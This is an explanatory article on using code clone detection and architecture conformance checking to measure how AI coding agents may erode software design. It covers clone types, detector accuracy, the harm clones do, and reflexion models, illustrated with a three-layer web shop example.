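# Measuring architectural erosion caused by AI coding agents with code clone detection

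## Architectural erosion and coding agents

Architectural erosion is the growing gap between a software system's intended structure and the actual structure of its code. The problem is much older than AI, but it matters more now that AI systems write and merge large amounts of code, often with little human review of how the new code fits the old. Researchers measure erosion with code clone detectors, which find repeated code, and architecture conformance checkers, which compare the connections between a system's parts with those its design allows. Most of these tools analyze a program's text without running it, whereas tests run the program and check the result.

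### Modules, dependencies and coupling

A large program consists of modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) treats a module as an assignment of responsibility, meaning a part of the system with its own job, such as storing prices or drawing a page. Code in one module uses code in another by calling its functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one task. An import statement at the top of a file usually makes those functions available. If module A needs module B to work, A depends on B, and this one-way relation is called a dependency.

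Coupling is the degree to which modules depend on each other. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) argued for few and simple connections, because a change or an error can spread through each connection to other parts of the system. In a decoupled design, modules have few connections, all through narrow, agreed interfaces, so a programmer can change one module without changing the others.

Parnas's example is a program that takes lines of text, produces versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. Parnas divided it into modules in two ways. In the first design, each processing step was a module, and the modules accessed the lines directly in memory. In the second, one module stored the lines, and the others got characters by calling its functions. Changing how the lines are stored would require changes to every module in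 the first design but only one in the second.

Yet Parnas noted that the two versions could be identical once translated into runnable form. They differ only in the forms that people use to change and understand a program, so testing the running program could not distinguish them.

### How code changes reach a system

A repository holds a system's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one recorded change. A pull request proposes merging one or more commits into the shared version, and a colleague often reviews it before the merge. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the system and compare the results with expected ones. Many teams run the suite automatically on every pull request, so a change that passes tends to look finished.

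A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, edits a repository, runs commands and delivers a change with little human help. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. Earlier assistants mostly suggested the next line as a programmer typed, whereas an agent plans the work and opens the pull request itself. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that by early 2026 between 22% and 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use.

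### Erosion and drift

The term "architectural erosion" comes from Perry and Wolf's *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (1992). They wanted to explain why systems become brittle with age, meaning that they resist change or at least resist changing gracefully, and they attributed this partly to two architectural problems, erosion and drift. Erosion results from violations of the architecture, which they compare to a builder removing load-bearing walls. Drift results from insensitivity to the architecture, when people add things without regard to its form. Drift leads less to disaster than to a system that adapts badly and has lost its clarity. It also makes erosion more likely, because an architecture that people can no longer discern is easy to violate.

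Erosion and drift are both defined by comparing two architectures. Perry and Wolf used the words "prescriptive" and "descriptive" for architectural styles, which can either limit a design or characterise one. In *Basic Concepts*, the slides for a chapter of their textbook, Taylor, Medvidovic and Dashofy apply the words to whole systems. The prescriptive architecture is the set of design decisions that reflect the architects' intent, and the descriptive architecture is the system as its programmers built it. Erosion means introducing a decision into the descriptive architecture that violates the prescriptive one. Drift means introducing a decision that the prescriptive architecture neither contains nor implies, but that does not violate it.

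Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an application that routes cargo from ports to warehouses. In the intended design, a clock component synchronizes ports, vehicles and warehouses. In the built system, the vehicle component has no link to the clock's connector, and an extra link lets the clock interact directly with the cargo router. Taylor and colleagues then ask which of the two architectures is correct. They point out that a prescriptive architecture need not be written down and may exist only in the architect's mind.

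Li, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding software architecture erosion*, reviewed 73 studies and added two qualifications to the textbook definition. The intended architecture is the one the team wants now, which may differ from the one it first documented. Erosion is a declining tendency in the health of the structure, so a breach that lasts only a version or two does not count. The textbook definition counts even a single forbidden decision as erosion. This difference matters in practice because a tool that inspects one commit can find a breach but not a tendency. *Warnings* (2022), a study of the breaches that developers point out in code review, offers a way to resolve this by treating breaches as symptoms of erosion. One forbidden import is then a violation, and violations that remain in the code accumulate into erosion.

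Architectural erosion can be present for a long time before it causes problems. Li and colleagues describe an incubation period in which a system performs well although its internal structure has already eroded.

*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. The debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute spent on the flawed code counts as interest. Erosion is one form of this technical debt and is easy to miss because immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer".

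### A web shop with three layers

An example web shop keeps its code in three folders: `ui` draws the pages, `service` holds the business logic, and `storage` accesses the database. Taylor and colleagues list this three-tier pattern among those widely used in modern systems. The shop's team has two dependency rules: `ui` may call only `service`, and `service` may call `storage`.

A developer asks a coding agent to add a page of discounted products. The repository already contains a function that turns cents into a price, but the agent does not use it.

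```python
# service/pricing.py: existing code
def format_price(cents):
    return f"€{cents / 100:.2f}"

# ui/discounts.py: the agent's new file
from storage import db

def show_amount(value):
    euros = value / 100
    return "€" + format(euros, ".2f")

def discount_page():
    rows = db.query("SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE discounted")
    return [(name, show_amount(price)) for name, price in rows]
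```

Every test passes because the page lists the right products at the right prices. The problems appear later, when the shop changes. When it starts to sell in Swedish kronor, a programmer updates `format_price`, but the discount page still prints euro signs. When the team moves prices into a separate table, it adapts `service`, the only layer that should need adapting, and the discount page stops working. Parnas's first version has the same problem. Other errors may be harder to notice. If `service` starts to filter out products that the shop may not sell in certain countries, the discount page will still list them, because its data do not pass through the filter.

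The agent did two separate things here, and each calls for its own question.

One can check whether the agent duplicated functionality by comparing the new code with the rest of the repository, without knowing the intended design. The comparison can still be hard, because duplicates such as `format_price` and `show_amount` can differ in name and layout, and clone detectors vary in how much rewriting they can handle.

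Checking whether the agent broke a boundary requires a statement of which dependencies the design allows, in addition to the rest of the code. With that statement, the check is simple in this case, because the line `from storage import db` is in a file under `ui`, where the rule forbids it.

Either fault can occur without the other, as the four possible versions of the discount page show.

| | Page gets its data from `service` | Page reads the database directly |
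|---|---|---|
| **Page uses `format_price`** | Neither fault | Broken boundary, no duplicate |
| **Page has its own formatter** | Duplicate, no broken boundary | Both faults, as in the code above |

In Perry and Wolf's terms, the direct database read is a violation, and such violations add up to erosion. The second formatter breaks neither of the team's rules, so it is closer to drift, if a three-line function counts as architectural at all. If the team also required all prices to pass through `pricing.py`, the same three lines would be a violation too.

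Avoiding one fault can cause the other. Suppose an earlier programmer had put `format_price` in `storage`. An agent working in `ui` could reuse the function, which would avoid a duplicate but break the boundary, or it might write a copy to respect the boundary. The clean solution is to move the function into `service`, but that is a larger change than the one requested. Agents could therefore reduce duplication by adding violations, and a study that counted only duplicates would record this as an improvement.

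Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) make a similar distinction in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, a study of Java projects. They observe that a duplicated block of code does not by itself create a component that too much else depends on. They cite Esposito and colleagues' finding that 33.8% of the warnings from static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, never occur together with an architectural smell (a suspect pattern in the dependency graph). Those warnings cover far more than duplication, so the figure supports the distinction only indirectly.

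### Why agents might erode a design, and why they might not

One hypothesis is that agents erode architecture because they lack memory of the project. A person who joins the web shop's team learns over some weeks, from the code and from colleagues, that pages do not access the database directly. Ghimire and Damian stress that an agent starts each session without memory of the project. It has the code it reads and whatever the developers provide, typically in a context file, a plain-text file of instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. If the layer rule exists only in the architect's mind, the agent might still infer it from the code, provided that every other page goes through `service`. But if a few old pages already read the database directly, the agent may well copy them and spread erosion that people began.

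A second hypothesis is that the agent sees too little of the system. Larsen and Moghaddam write that agentic tools operate at the scope of files and functions, while architecture lies in the relations between modules. An agent that opened only the `ui` folder would find no price formatter there and, from what it had seen, would have good reason to write one. Larsen and Moghaddam took this limited scope as a premise and a reason to expect harm, but did not measure it. The premise is also slightly at odds with their description of the same tools as able to edit and refactor code across multiple files. Whether an agent looks beyond the files it edits probably depends on the agent and the task.

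The opposite hypothesis is that agents should do well at this, because they can search a whole repository quickly. An agent can search every file for the word "price" before it writes any code, and so could find a price formatter that a newcomer might not know exists. There is little evidence for this hypothesis so far. Ghimire and Damian had language models search large codebases for imports that broke stated rules. The models returned a file and a line as evidence, which human reviewers then checked. Ghimire and Damian say the models made a review of that size practical. Two labellers, both running the same model with different prompts, agreed on 84% of the rules that the study's import checker had flagged as broken from the start. They agreed more often on simpler tasks, and Ghimire and Damian attribute the difference to labels that depended on what a rule's author had meant.

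Models can help find forbidden imports when someone tells them to look, but an agent told to build a discount page may never search for them. Text search also works best with familiar words, so it finds `format_price` easily but could miss the same function under the name `render_amount`.

Human developers also erode architectures. Taylor and colleagues list reasons why people change a system without first revising its design, including sloppiness, short deadlines, the lack of a documented architecture and inadequate tools. Deadlines presumably affect agents less, and missing documentation may affect them more. The web shop's fault, a page that reads the database, also has parallels in systems that predate coding agents. *Architectural Degradation*, a set of slides by Medvidović on such systems, shows the same kind of shortcut in the grid-computing system Pegasus, where layers are skipped.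 A count of violations in agents' code therefore means little without a count for people doing comparable work.

The hypotheses could all be true, but they imply different results. If missing memory is the main cause, agents should commit fewer violations once developers give them the rules in writing. If the partial view is the cause, duplicates should become more common as repositories grow and as the existing function lies further from the file being edited. If search makes up for both, agents should duplicate least where the existing function has an obvious name, and should do no worse than a human who is new to the same code.

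## Code clones and how tools find them

A code clone is a piece of code that repeats another's text, structure or behavior. Two clone detectors can report very different clones in the same code because they compare different representations of it. Any claim that agents duplicate more code than people do therefore depends on which clones the tool can find.

### The four clone types

Researchers sort clones into four types by how the two pieces of code differ. Suppose the web shop has a function that adds up the prices in an order, and the repository contains four other versions of it.

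```python
# Original
def order_total(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total

# Type 1: identical apart from layout and comments
def order_total(prices):
    total = 0  # in cents

    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total

# Type 2: renamed
def basket_sum(items):
    result = 0
    for item in items:
        result += item
    return result

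# Type 3: edited
def order_total(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price is None:
            continue
        total += price
    return total

# Type 4: written differently, same function
def basket_sum(items):
    return sum(items)
```

The examples follow the definitions in *SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015), which describes a clone detector of the same name. Type 2 clones may differ in fixed values as well as names, and Type 3 clones may have statements added, removed or changed.

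Only the definition of Type 4 refers to what the code does. A Type 3 clone can behave differently from the original. For example, the edited copy above skips missing prices, whereas the original would crash on one. No agreed amount of editing separates Type 3 from Type 4, and the shop's two price formatters, `format_price` and `show_amount`, are somewhere near the border.

Clone types matter for agents because people often duplicate code by copying and pasting, while an agent may write the same thing from scratch. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expect language models to produce mainly Type 4 clones. They infer this from the probabilistic way models generate text, and did not count how many clones of each type agents wrote.

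### How detectors compare code

CCFinder, PMD CPD and jscpd match sequences of tokens. A token is the smallest meaningful unit of code, such as a name, a number, a keyword or a symbol. The tool splits each file into tokens and drops spacing and comments, which removes every Type 1 difference. It may then normalize the tokens by replacing all names with one placeholder, so that `total += price` and `result += item` both become `x += x` and the Type 2 copy matches the original exactly. The tool then looks for runs of tokens that occur more than once. CPD and jscpd compute a number, called a hash, from each run of a set length and compare only runs with equal hashes. CCFinder puts the whole sequence into a suffix tree, an index in which repeated runs share a branch.

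Token matching is fast and needs little knowledge of the programming language, but any edit interrupts a match. In the Type 3 copy, the two new lines split one long match into two short ones, and both may fall below the minimum length. Renaming can also prevent a match. CPD ignores names only for some languages and only if the user asks, and jscpd compares names as written.

*Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2009) extended token matching to allow gaps. Its detector searches a suffix tree for sequences that are a small edit distance apart. Edit distance here is the number of statements one must insert, remove or change to turn one sequence into the other.

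SourcererCC ignores the order of tokens altogether. It treats each block of code as a bag of tokens, recording how often each keyword, name and value occurs and leaving out operators such as `+`. Two blocks A and B count as clones if

|A ∩ B| ≥ ⌈θ × max(|A|, |B|)⌉

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of tokens the blocks share, |A| and |B| are their sizes, θ is a threshold that the user sets, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For example, if the blocks have 20 and 24 tokens and the threshold is 0.7, the threshold times the larger size is 0.7 × 24 = 16.8, so the blocks must share at least 17 tokens. At most three of the smaller block's tokens can be missing from the larger one.

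The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of blocks, so comparing them all would take too long in a large codebase. Sajnani and colleagues avoid most comparisons by sorting the tokens in each block from rare to common. If two blocks share 17 tokens, the rarest shared token must come early in both. SourcererCC therefore indexes only the first n − ⌈θn⌉ + 1 tokens of a block of n tokens, which is seven for the smaller block and eight for the larger, and skips the pair if the two lists share no token. It also drops a pair during the comparison if too few tokens remain to reach 17 matches. For example, if the first shared token is the sixth in the smaller block, only 14 tokens remain after it, so the overlap cannot exceed 15. With these shortcuts, SourcererCC searched 250 million lines on one ordinary computer in four and a half days.

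SourcererCC ignores token order, so it can find clones even when someone has moved their statements or inserted code between them. Renamed clones are harder to find because names count as tokens. The body of `order_total` has ten tokens by this method, and a threshold of 0.7 requires seven to match, but the fully renamed version shares only four (`0`, `for`, `in` and `return`). The Type 3 copy also fails, though narrowly, because it has 15 tokens and shares ten when the threshold requires 11. The same two-line edit would hardly change the proportion of shared tokens in a function ten times as long.

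Other tools compare syntax trees, which a parser builds from the code. A loop, for example, is a node, and the statements inside it are its branches. Baxter and colleagues, in *Clone Detection Using Abstract Syntax Trees* (1998), sorted subtrees into buckets by hash and compared only those in the same bucket. Deckard instead represents each subtree as a vector (a list of numbers) that counts each kind of node in it, then groups nearby vectors. If we count only assignments, loops, conditions, returns and calls, in that order, the original function is (2, 1, 0, 1, 0), the Type 3 copy is (2, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the Type 4 version, which uses `sum`, is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The Type 3 copy is close to the original, while the Type 4 version is far from it. This method can also group unrelated functions, because many short functions consist of a loop, two assignments and a return.

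NiCad is a hybrid tool that parses the code to find the functions, prints them in a standard layout, optionally replaces the names, and then compares the result line by line as text. The score depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appear in both functions in the same order. With names replaced and one statement to a line, the original has five lines and the Type 3 copy has those five plus two more, so 29% of the copy's lines have no counterpart. This pair is a clone under the 30% limit on unmatched lines that *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection* (Heinze, 2026) used, but not under the 20% limit that *Comparative Stability of Cloned and Non-cloned Code* (2015) used for Type 3.

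Some detectors compare program graphs instead of text. In a program dependence graph, each statement is a node, and an edge means that one statement uses a value from another or determines whether the other runs. Swapping two independent statements leaves the graph unchanged, so a graph-based detector can still match the reordered code. Searching for similar subgraphs is slow, though, and Juergens and colleagues judged two early methods unworkable for industrial systems. An edit that adds a dependency can also hide a clone. *StoneDetector* (Heinze, Schäfer and Amme, 2025) uses a simpler structure, the dominator tree, which places each step below one that every route through the code to that step must pass. The tool compares paths through this tree as text.

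None of these methods is likely to detect the Type 4 version, because its loop runs inside Python's built-in `sum` and the shop's own code contains no loop to match.

Embeddings might find it. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of code into a vector, ideally so that pieces with similar meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

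cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more. Huang and colleagues use the cosine to compare new functions with existing ones, and their Max Redundancy Score is the highest cosine in a pull request.

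Choosing the cosine similarity above which two functions count as clones is difficult. A function that adds tax and one that removes it have similar vocabulary and could easily get similar vectors. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026), a study of a language for blockchain programs, shows that the results also depend heavily on the embedding model. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o summarize each function, embedded the summaries with three models, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a clone. One general text model found 31% of the clones and correctly rejected 84% of the other pairs. A second found 85% and rejected 28%. CodeBERT, a model trained on source code, found 93% but also labeled every non-clone a clone. Using the same threshold for all three models may explain part of the difference.

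### Clone coverage

Clone coverage is the share of a codebase's lines that are inside at least one detected clone. It counts the original as well as the copies, so if an agent duplicates a 20-line function that had no clone before, the count rises by 40 lines, and a further copy adds 20. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark for coding agents, combines cloned lines with other wasteful lines in a measure called verbosity.

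Coverage depends heavily on two settings, the minimum clone length and normalization. Imagine a codebase of 1,000 lines that contains these pairs of functions:

- one identical pair of 30 lines each
- four renamed pairs of 20 lines each
- five identical pairs of eight lines each
- ten renamed pairs of six lines each

A token-matching tool could then report any of four figures for the same code.

| | Names compared as written | Names replaced by a placeholder |
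|---|---|---|
| **Minimum of 10 lines** | 6% | 22% |
| **Minimum of 5 lines** | 14% | 42% |

No single setting is correct. A lower minimum length admits more real clones, but also more short passages that are alike by chance. Replacing names also adds false matches, because many unrelated lines become identical once all names are the same. Juergens and colleagues adjusted normalization for each language to keep false reports down. They required at least ten statements for C# and Java but 20 for Cobol, which is wordier. Sajnani and colleagues used minimums of six, ten and 15 lines in different experiments within one study, and chose ten for their largest search because six might have produced too many clones. *On the Effectiveness of Clone Detection for Detecting IoT-related Vulnerable Clones* (2021) notes that a lower similarity threshold can find more vulnerable copies but also brings more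 false reports.

Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same tool with the same settings. Even then, they can miss duplicated short functions, which agents could produce in large numbers. The shop's price formatters, for example, have bodies of one and two lines, so every minimum above excludes them, however well the tool compares code. An agent could write dozens of such duplicate helpers without changing the coverage figure.

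### How accurate the detectors are

Recall is the share of the real clones that a detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real clones.

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

If a codebase has 100 clone pairs and a tool reports 80 pairs, of which 60 are real, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. Heinze warns that a tool can get perfect recall by reporting every pair, so both figures are necessary.

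Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing all the clones in advance. Sajnani and colleagues avoided this problem by creating artificial clones. Their framework took a real function, made one typical edit, inserted the result into a program, and checked whether each tool found it. For Java, the recall of four of the tools was as follows.

| Tool | What it compares | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
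|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFinderX | Token sequences | 99% | 70% | 0% |
| Deckard | Syntax trees | 39% | 39% | 37% |
| NiCad | Normalized text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SourcererCC | Token overlap | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores apply to functions of at least 15 lines with a single edit each. The overlap calculation for `basket_sum` shows that they do not apply to a short function whose identifiers have been renamed throughout.

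To test tools on real clones, researchers mostly rely on BigCloneBench, a collection of eight million clone pairs from 25,000 Java projects. Its makers searched for methods that perform one of 43 tasks, such as copying a file, and had people check them. They counted any two methods that perform the same task as clones. *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2015) uses the collection to measure the recall of ten tools.

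This is a loose standard, because two methods that both copy a file may do different things otherwise. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) checked 406 pairs that the benchmark lists as Type 4 or weakly similar Type 3, and found that 379 of them (93%) did not have similar functionality. They also identified 139 papers whose results on semantic clones are in doubt as a result. The criticism applies mainly to studies that use the benchmark to train and test neural networks on Type 4 clones, a use it was not designed for.

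Heinze tested five such networks trained on BigCloneBench. Their F1 scores were 0.93 to 0.95 on held-out pairs from the same benchmark, but fell by about 41% on average on four other collections of Java code. CodeBERT did worst on SeSaMe, a collection drawn from production code such as Google's Guava library. It found 94% of the clones, but only 15% of its reports were correct. On the same collection, NiCad found 45% of the clones, and all of its reports were correct.

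Heinze concludes that NiCad generally outperforms the neural networks on unfamiliar code, but this conclusion depends on trying many thresholds for each tool. At its normal threshold, NiCad found only 2% of the clones in two of the four collections.

Precision in a benchmark is also a poor guide to precision in a repository, where almost all pairs of functions are unrelated. UniXcoder, one of Heinze's five models, had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.53 on a collection of 1,000 clones and 1,000 non-clones, which implies that it wrongly reported about 15% of the non-clones. Sajnani and colleagues mention a small program, Cook, with almost a million pairs of functions. At the same error rate, UniXcoder would report nearly 150,000 false clones in it. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but also lower the recall.

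### Detectors on code written by AI

The conventional tools date from a time when people wrote nearly all code. Alam, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Are Classical Clone Detectors Good Enough For the AI Era?*, tested nine detectors on clones written by GPT-3. The nine included PMD CPD, Deckard, StoneDetector and two neural networks, CodeBERT and ASTNN. For comparison, Alam and colleagues ran the same tools on BigCloneBench and SemanticCloneBench, which pairs answers to the same Stack Overflow question.

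The conventional tools still worked well on the AI-written clones, especially the tools with good normalization, although some did notably better or worse than on human code. The neural networks found more clones, but Heinze cites their precision in this study as 0.51 to 0.54. Guessing would achieve a precision of 0.5 in a collection with equal numbers of clones and non-clones.

The result is encouraging for running an ordinary detector on an agent's code, but the AI-written clones may have been unusually easy to detect. They come from *GPTCloneBench*, a benchmark by Alam, Roy and colleagues (2023). The team gave GPT-3 an existing function and asked for variants, then filtered and checked the output. From 79,928 pairs they kept 37,149 semantic clones within one language and 20,770 across languages. GPT-3 could reuse the original's names and layout, but an agent that duplicates a function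 because it never found the original can't. GPT-3 is also several generations older than the models in current agents.

The benchmark's labels can also mislead. Its 19,288 "false semantic" pairs are in fact Type 1 and Type 2 clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point out that the label excludes these pairs from the semantic category but does not show that the two functions do different things. A researcher who treated them as non-clones would count a detector's correct matches as false positives.

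*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much rewriting a detector can tolerate. The study ran 14 detectors on three code collections before and after applying 51 kinds of rewrite that leave a program's behavior unchanged, such as turning `a < b` into `b > a` or `5` into `5 + 0`. Detectors based on tokens, trees or graphs started with an F1 score above 90% in 25 cases, and in 21 of these they lost at least ten points after all the rewrites were applied. The number of edits alone did not explain the losses. Two alternative rewrites at the same place could cause errors on different code pairs.

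Applying all 51 rewrites at once produces stranger code than an agent would normally write, so the losses may overstate the problem. However, Xu and colleagues left out changes that replace one library function with another or use a different algorithm. An agent could plausibly make a change of this kind, such as replacing a loop with `sum`.

Large language models can also judge pairs directly, but the evidence on how well they do so conflicts. *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) compared detectors at matching corresponding code in a study of static analyzers. The best language model, GPT-OSS, reached an F1 score of 0.90 on production code and 0.92 on test code, against 0.85 and 0.68 for the best traditional tool. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek on clones of unfamiliar functions.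 According to Heinze, these models generally did worse than CodeBERT or ASTNN. The tasks differed, and newer models may well do better than those of 2025. Sending a million pairs of functions to a language model would also be too expensive, so a cheaper method has to select the candidates first, and the language model cannot recover any clones that method misses.

Tools can thus measure Type 1 to 3 clones with known and fairly stable errors. *Executable but Not Reproducible?*, which tried to run 84 published detectors, found that those based on text, tokens and trees mostly still ran, while researchers often could not reproduce the learning-based ones. Type 4 figures are much less certain. A conventional tool may report few clones in code with a great deal of rewritten duplication, and when a neural network reports many clones, most of them may be false.

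### Whether clones do harm

A clone can lead to a fault when someone changes one copy and forgets the other, as happened with the shop's prices in kronor.

Juergens and colleagues measured how often this happens. They studied five systems in production use: three C# programs from the reinsurer Munich Re, a Cobol program from a life insurer and an open-source Java program. They used a detector that tolerates small edits, and 1,427 groups of clones remained after they removed false reports. In 724 of these groups the copies were inconsistent, meaning they differed by more than names and values. They showed the inconsistent groups to the systems' developers, using a sample for the Cobol program, and asked whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault.

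The developers judged 203 of the groups to be unintentionally inconsistent and confirmed faults in 107 of those, or about half. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused other errors that users could notice, and 46 had no visible effect.

It is less clear whether cloned code has more faults than other code. Juergens and colleagues did not know the overall fault rates of the five systems, so they compared their average of 48.1 faults per 1,000 inconsistent lines with a range of 0.1 to 50 from the literature. Their average gives each system equal weight. Dividing all 107 faults by all 3,371 inconsistent lines gives about 32 per 1,000, which is still high but well within the range. The 107 faults are solid evidence that inconsistent clones can reveal bugs, but the comparison with ordinary code is weak.

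Earlier studies had found little connection between clones and problems in code. Juergens and colleagues cite one in which only half the clones in several open-source systems changed consistently, and few of the others became consistent later, which suggests that many copies are changed independently. Two other studies found no systematic link between cloning and how code changes. Juergens and colleagues object that these studies relied on change histories, in which a forgotten fix looks the same as a deliberate difference.

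How much harm clones do seems to depend a lot on whether developers know about them. In the Cobol system, whose maintainers routinely searched for duplicates before changing anything, only 10% of the inconsistencies were unintentional, against 28% on average. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) found that 17% of the Type 3 clones in three Java systems at one company contained faults, but the developers changed most of these clones together and fixed half of the faults consistently. The researchers suggest that awareness of the clones may explain why the link with faults was weak.

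Agents have no memory between sessions, so they don't know about copies unless they search for them or someone has listed them. Type 4 copies are the hardest to find, so they may also be the most likely to go unfixed when another copy is fixed, although none of these studies tested that.

Cory Kapser and Michael Godfrey had defended cloning in *"Cloning Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2008) before Juergens and colleagues published their study. The paper describes several ways developers deliberately use cloning as an engineering tool. For example, a team may copy a whole subsystem to try out a new feature without destabilizing the version customers use. Kapser and Godfrey examined clones in the Apache web server and the spreadsheet program Gnumeric and judged that as many as 71% could be considered good for maintainability.

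The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Juergens and colleagues traced the harm to unintentional inconsistencies between clones. Nearly three quarters of the inconsistencies they found were intentional, which fits the view that developers often copy code because they want the copies to diverge.

Copying can also avoid a dependency. Rob Pike, a designer of the Go programming language, put it as a proverb, "A little copying is better than a little dependency." If `ui` needs a price formatter that sits in `storage`, which it isn't allowed to import, a two-line copy might be better than a forbidden import until someone moves the original. The argument is much weaker for a 300-line tax calculation, because every change in the law would require the same edit in both places. Whether a copy is justified depends on how much code it contains and whether it has to change with the original,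 but a clone detector can measure only the amount of code.

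## Checking code against an intended architecture

The web shop's discount page reads the database directly, a second fault that a clone detector can't find. Conformance checking can find it by comparing the dependencies in the code with those the intended architecture allows. The comparison is simple, but extracting every dependency is harder, and obtaining a statement of the intended architecture is often harder still.

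### Reflexion models

Engineers often sketch a system as boxes and arrows, and the sketch almost always differs from the code. In *Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) developed a way to compare the two. Their method produces a reflexion model, which shows where the sketch and the code agree and differ.

The engineer first draws the modules and the dependencies expected between them. The shop's team draws `ui`, `service` and `storage`, with arrows from `ui` to `service` and from `service` to `storage`. Suppose the team also draws a fourth module, `audit`, which should log every price change, and an arrow from `service` to `audit`.

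Next, the engineer maps files to modules. Each line of the mapping pairs a file name pattern with a module, so four lines cover the whole shop.

```
ui/.*        → ui
service/.*   → service
storage/.*   → storage
audit/.*     → audit
```

A tool then extracts the dependencies from the source code. For the shop these are import statements, but they can also be function calls or uses of shared data. The tool replaces each file with its module and compares the resulting arrows with the drawing. If H is the set of arrows in the drawing and S the set of arrows found in the code, then

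convergences = H ∩ S

divergences = S \ H

absences = H \ S

A convergence is an arrow that appears in both the drawing and the code, a divergence appears only in the code, and an absence appears only in the drawing. Here is the shop's reflexion model, with made-up import counts.

| Dependency | Imports in the code | In the drawing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ui` → `service` | 14 | Yes | Convergence |
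| `service` → `storage` | 9 | Yes | Convergence |
| `ui` → `storage` | 1 | No | Divergence |
| `service` → `audit` | 0 | Yes | Absence |

The divergence is the agent's line `from storage import db`. The absence may mean that nobody has built the logging yet, or that price changes now go unrecorded.

Finally, the engineer has to interpret the differences, because a divergence can come from a mistake in the code, the mapping or the drawing. Murphy and colleagues describe a developer who knew Unix well and used the method to study NetBSD, a version of Unix with 250,000 lines of code. Seven lines of mapping covered the memory system. The model showed unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk. The developer concluded that the file system contained optimizations that relied on information from the pager, which anyone changing either module would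 need to know.

In another case, students at the University of Washington had trouble changing a compiler used for teaching. Murphy and colleagues compared it with the conventional compiler design and found meaningful divergences between almost all pairs of modules. They think these divergences partly explain the students' trouble.

The drawing of the intended architecture doesn't have to be complete or detailed at the start. Murphy (1996) stresses in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* that an engineer can begin with a coarse mapping, refine it over time and leave out parts of the system that don't matter for the task. A Microsoft engineer recomputed the model of Excel several times a day for four weeks, and the mapping grew to almost 1,000 entries.

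Leaving parts of the code out of the mapping can hide violations, because a file that matches no line of the mapping drops out of the comparison. If the agent had put its discount page in a new folder, `promotions`, the direct database read would have produced no divergence. In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, Buckley, Ali and colleagues watched five experienced developers, most of them architects, apply the method to their own systems at four financial companies. Three of the five had trouble keeping track of the code they had not yet mapped.

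Comparing arrows can also miss faults. The other pages get their data from `service`, so the arrow from `ui` to `service` remains a convergence even though the discount page never uses it. A single divergent arrow can also represent many lines of code. In a banking system that Buckley and colleagues studied, the last round of one session added three violating arrows, which represented 1,156 dependencies. Two systems could therefore rank differently depending on whether a study counts arrows or dependencies.

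### Dependency rules and design structure matrices

A team can also state its architecture as a list of dependency rules. Some rules forbid one part of the system from importing another, like the shop's rule for `ui` and `storage`. Others allow only one part to use a dependency. In Ghimire and Damian's example, only the database folder may import Prisma, a library for database access. A rule can also ban a library everywhere, perhaps because the team is replacing it.

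The main difference between a list of prohibitions and a reflexion model is that the list allows any import no rule mentions, while the reflexion model counts any dependency missing from the drawing as a divergence. A list is easier to start with because even one rule is useful, but an agent can add a new kind of dependency without breaking any rule. Rules can express finer distinctions than a drawing, but a drawing gives a better overview of the system.

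A design structure matrix puts the same information in a table, with the modules listed in the same order along both sides. Here each number counts the imports from the module in the row to the module in the column.

| | `ui` | `service` | `storage` |
|---|---|---|---|
| **`ui`** | – | 14 | 1 |
| **`service`** | 0 | – | 9 |
| **`storage`** | 0 | 0 | – |

If the modules are listed from the top layer to the bottom, every number below the diagonal marks an import in the wrong direction. For example, if someone made `storage` import `format_price` from `service`, a 1 would appear in the bottom row. Since `service` already imports `storage`, the two modules would form a cycle. Large systems are easier to read in this form than as a diagram with hundreds of crossing arrows.

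The agent's forbidden import is above the diagonal, though, where imports point down as they should. It skips a layer without reversing direction, so the shape of the matrix doesn't reveal it, and the team still needs a rule for that cell.

### One rule in a current tool

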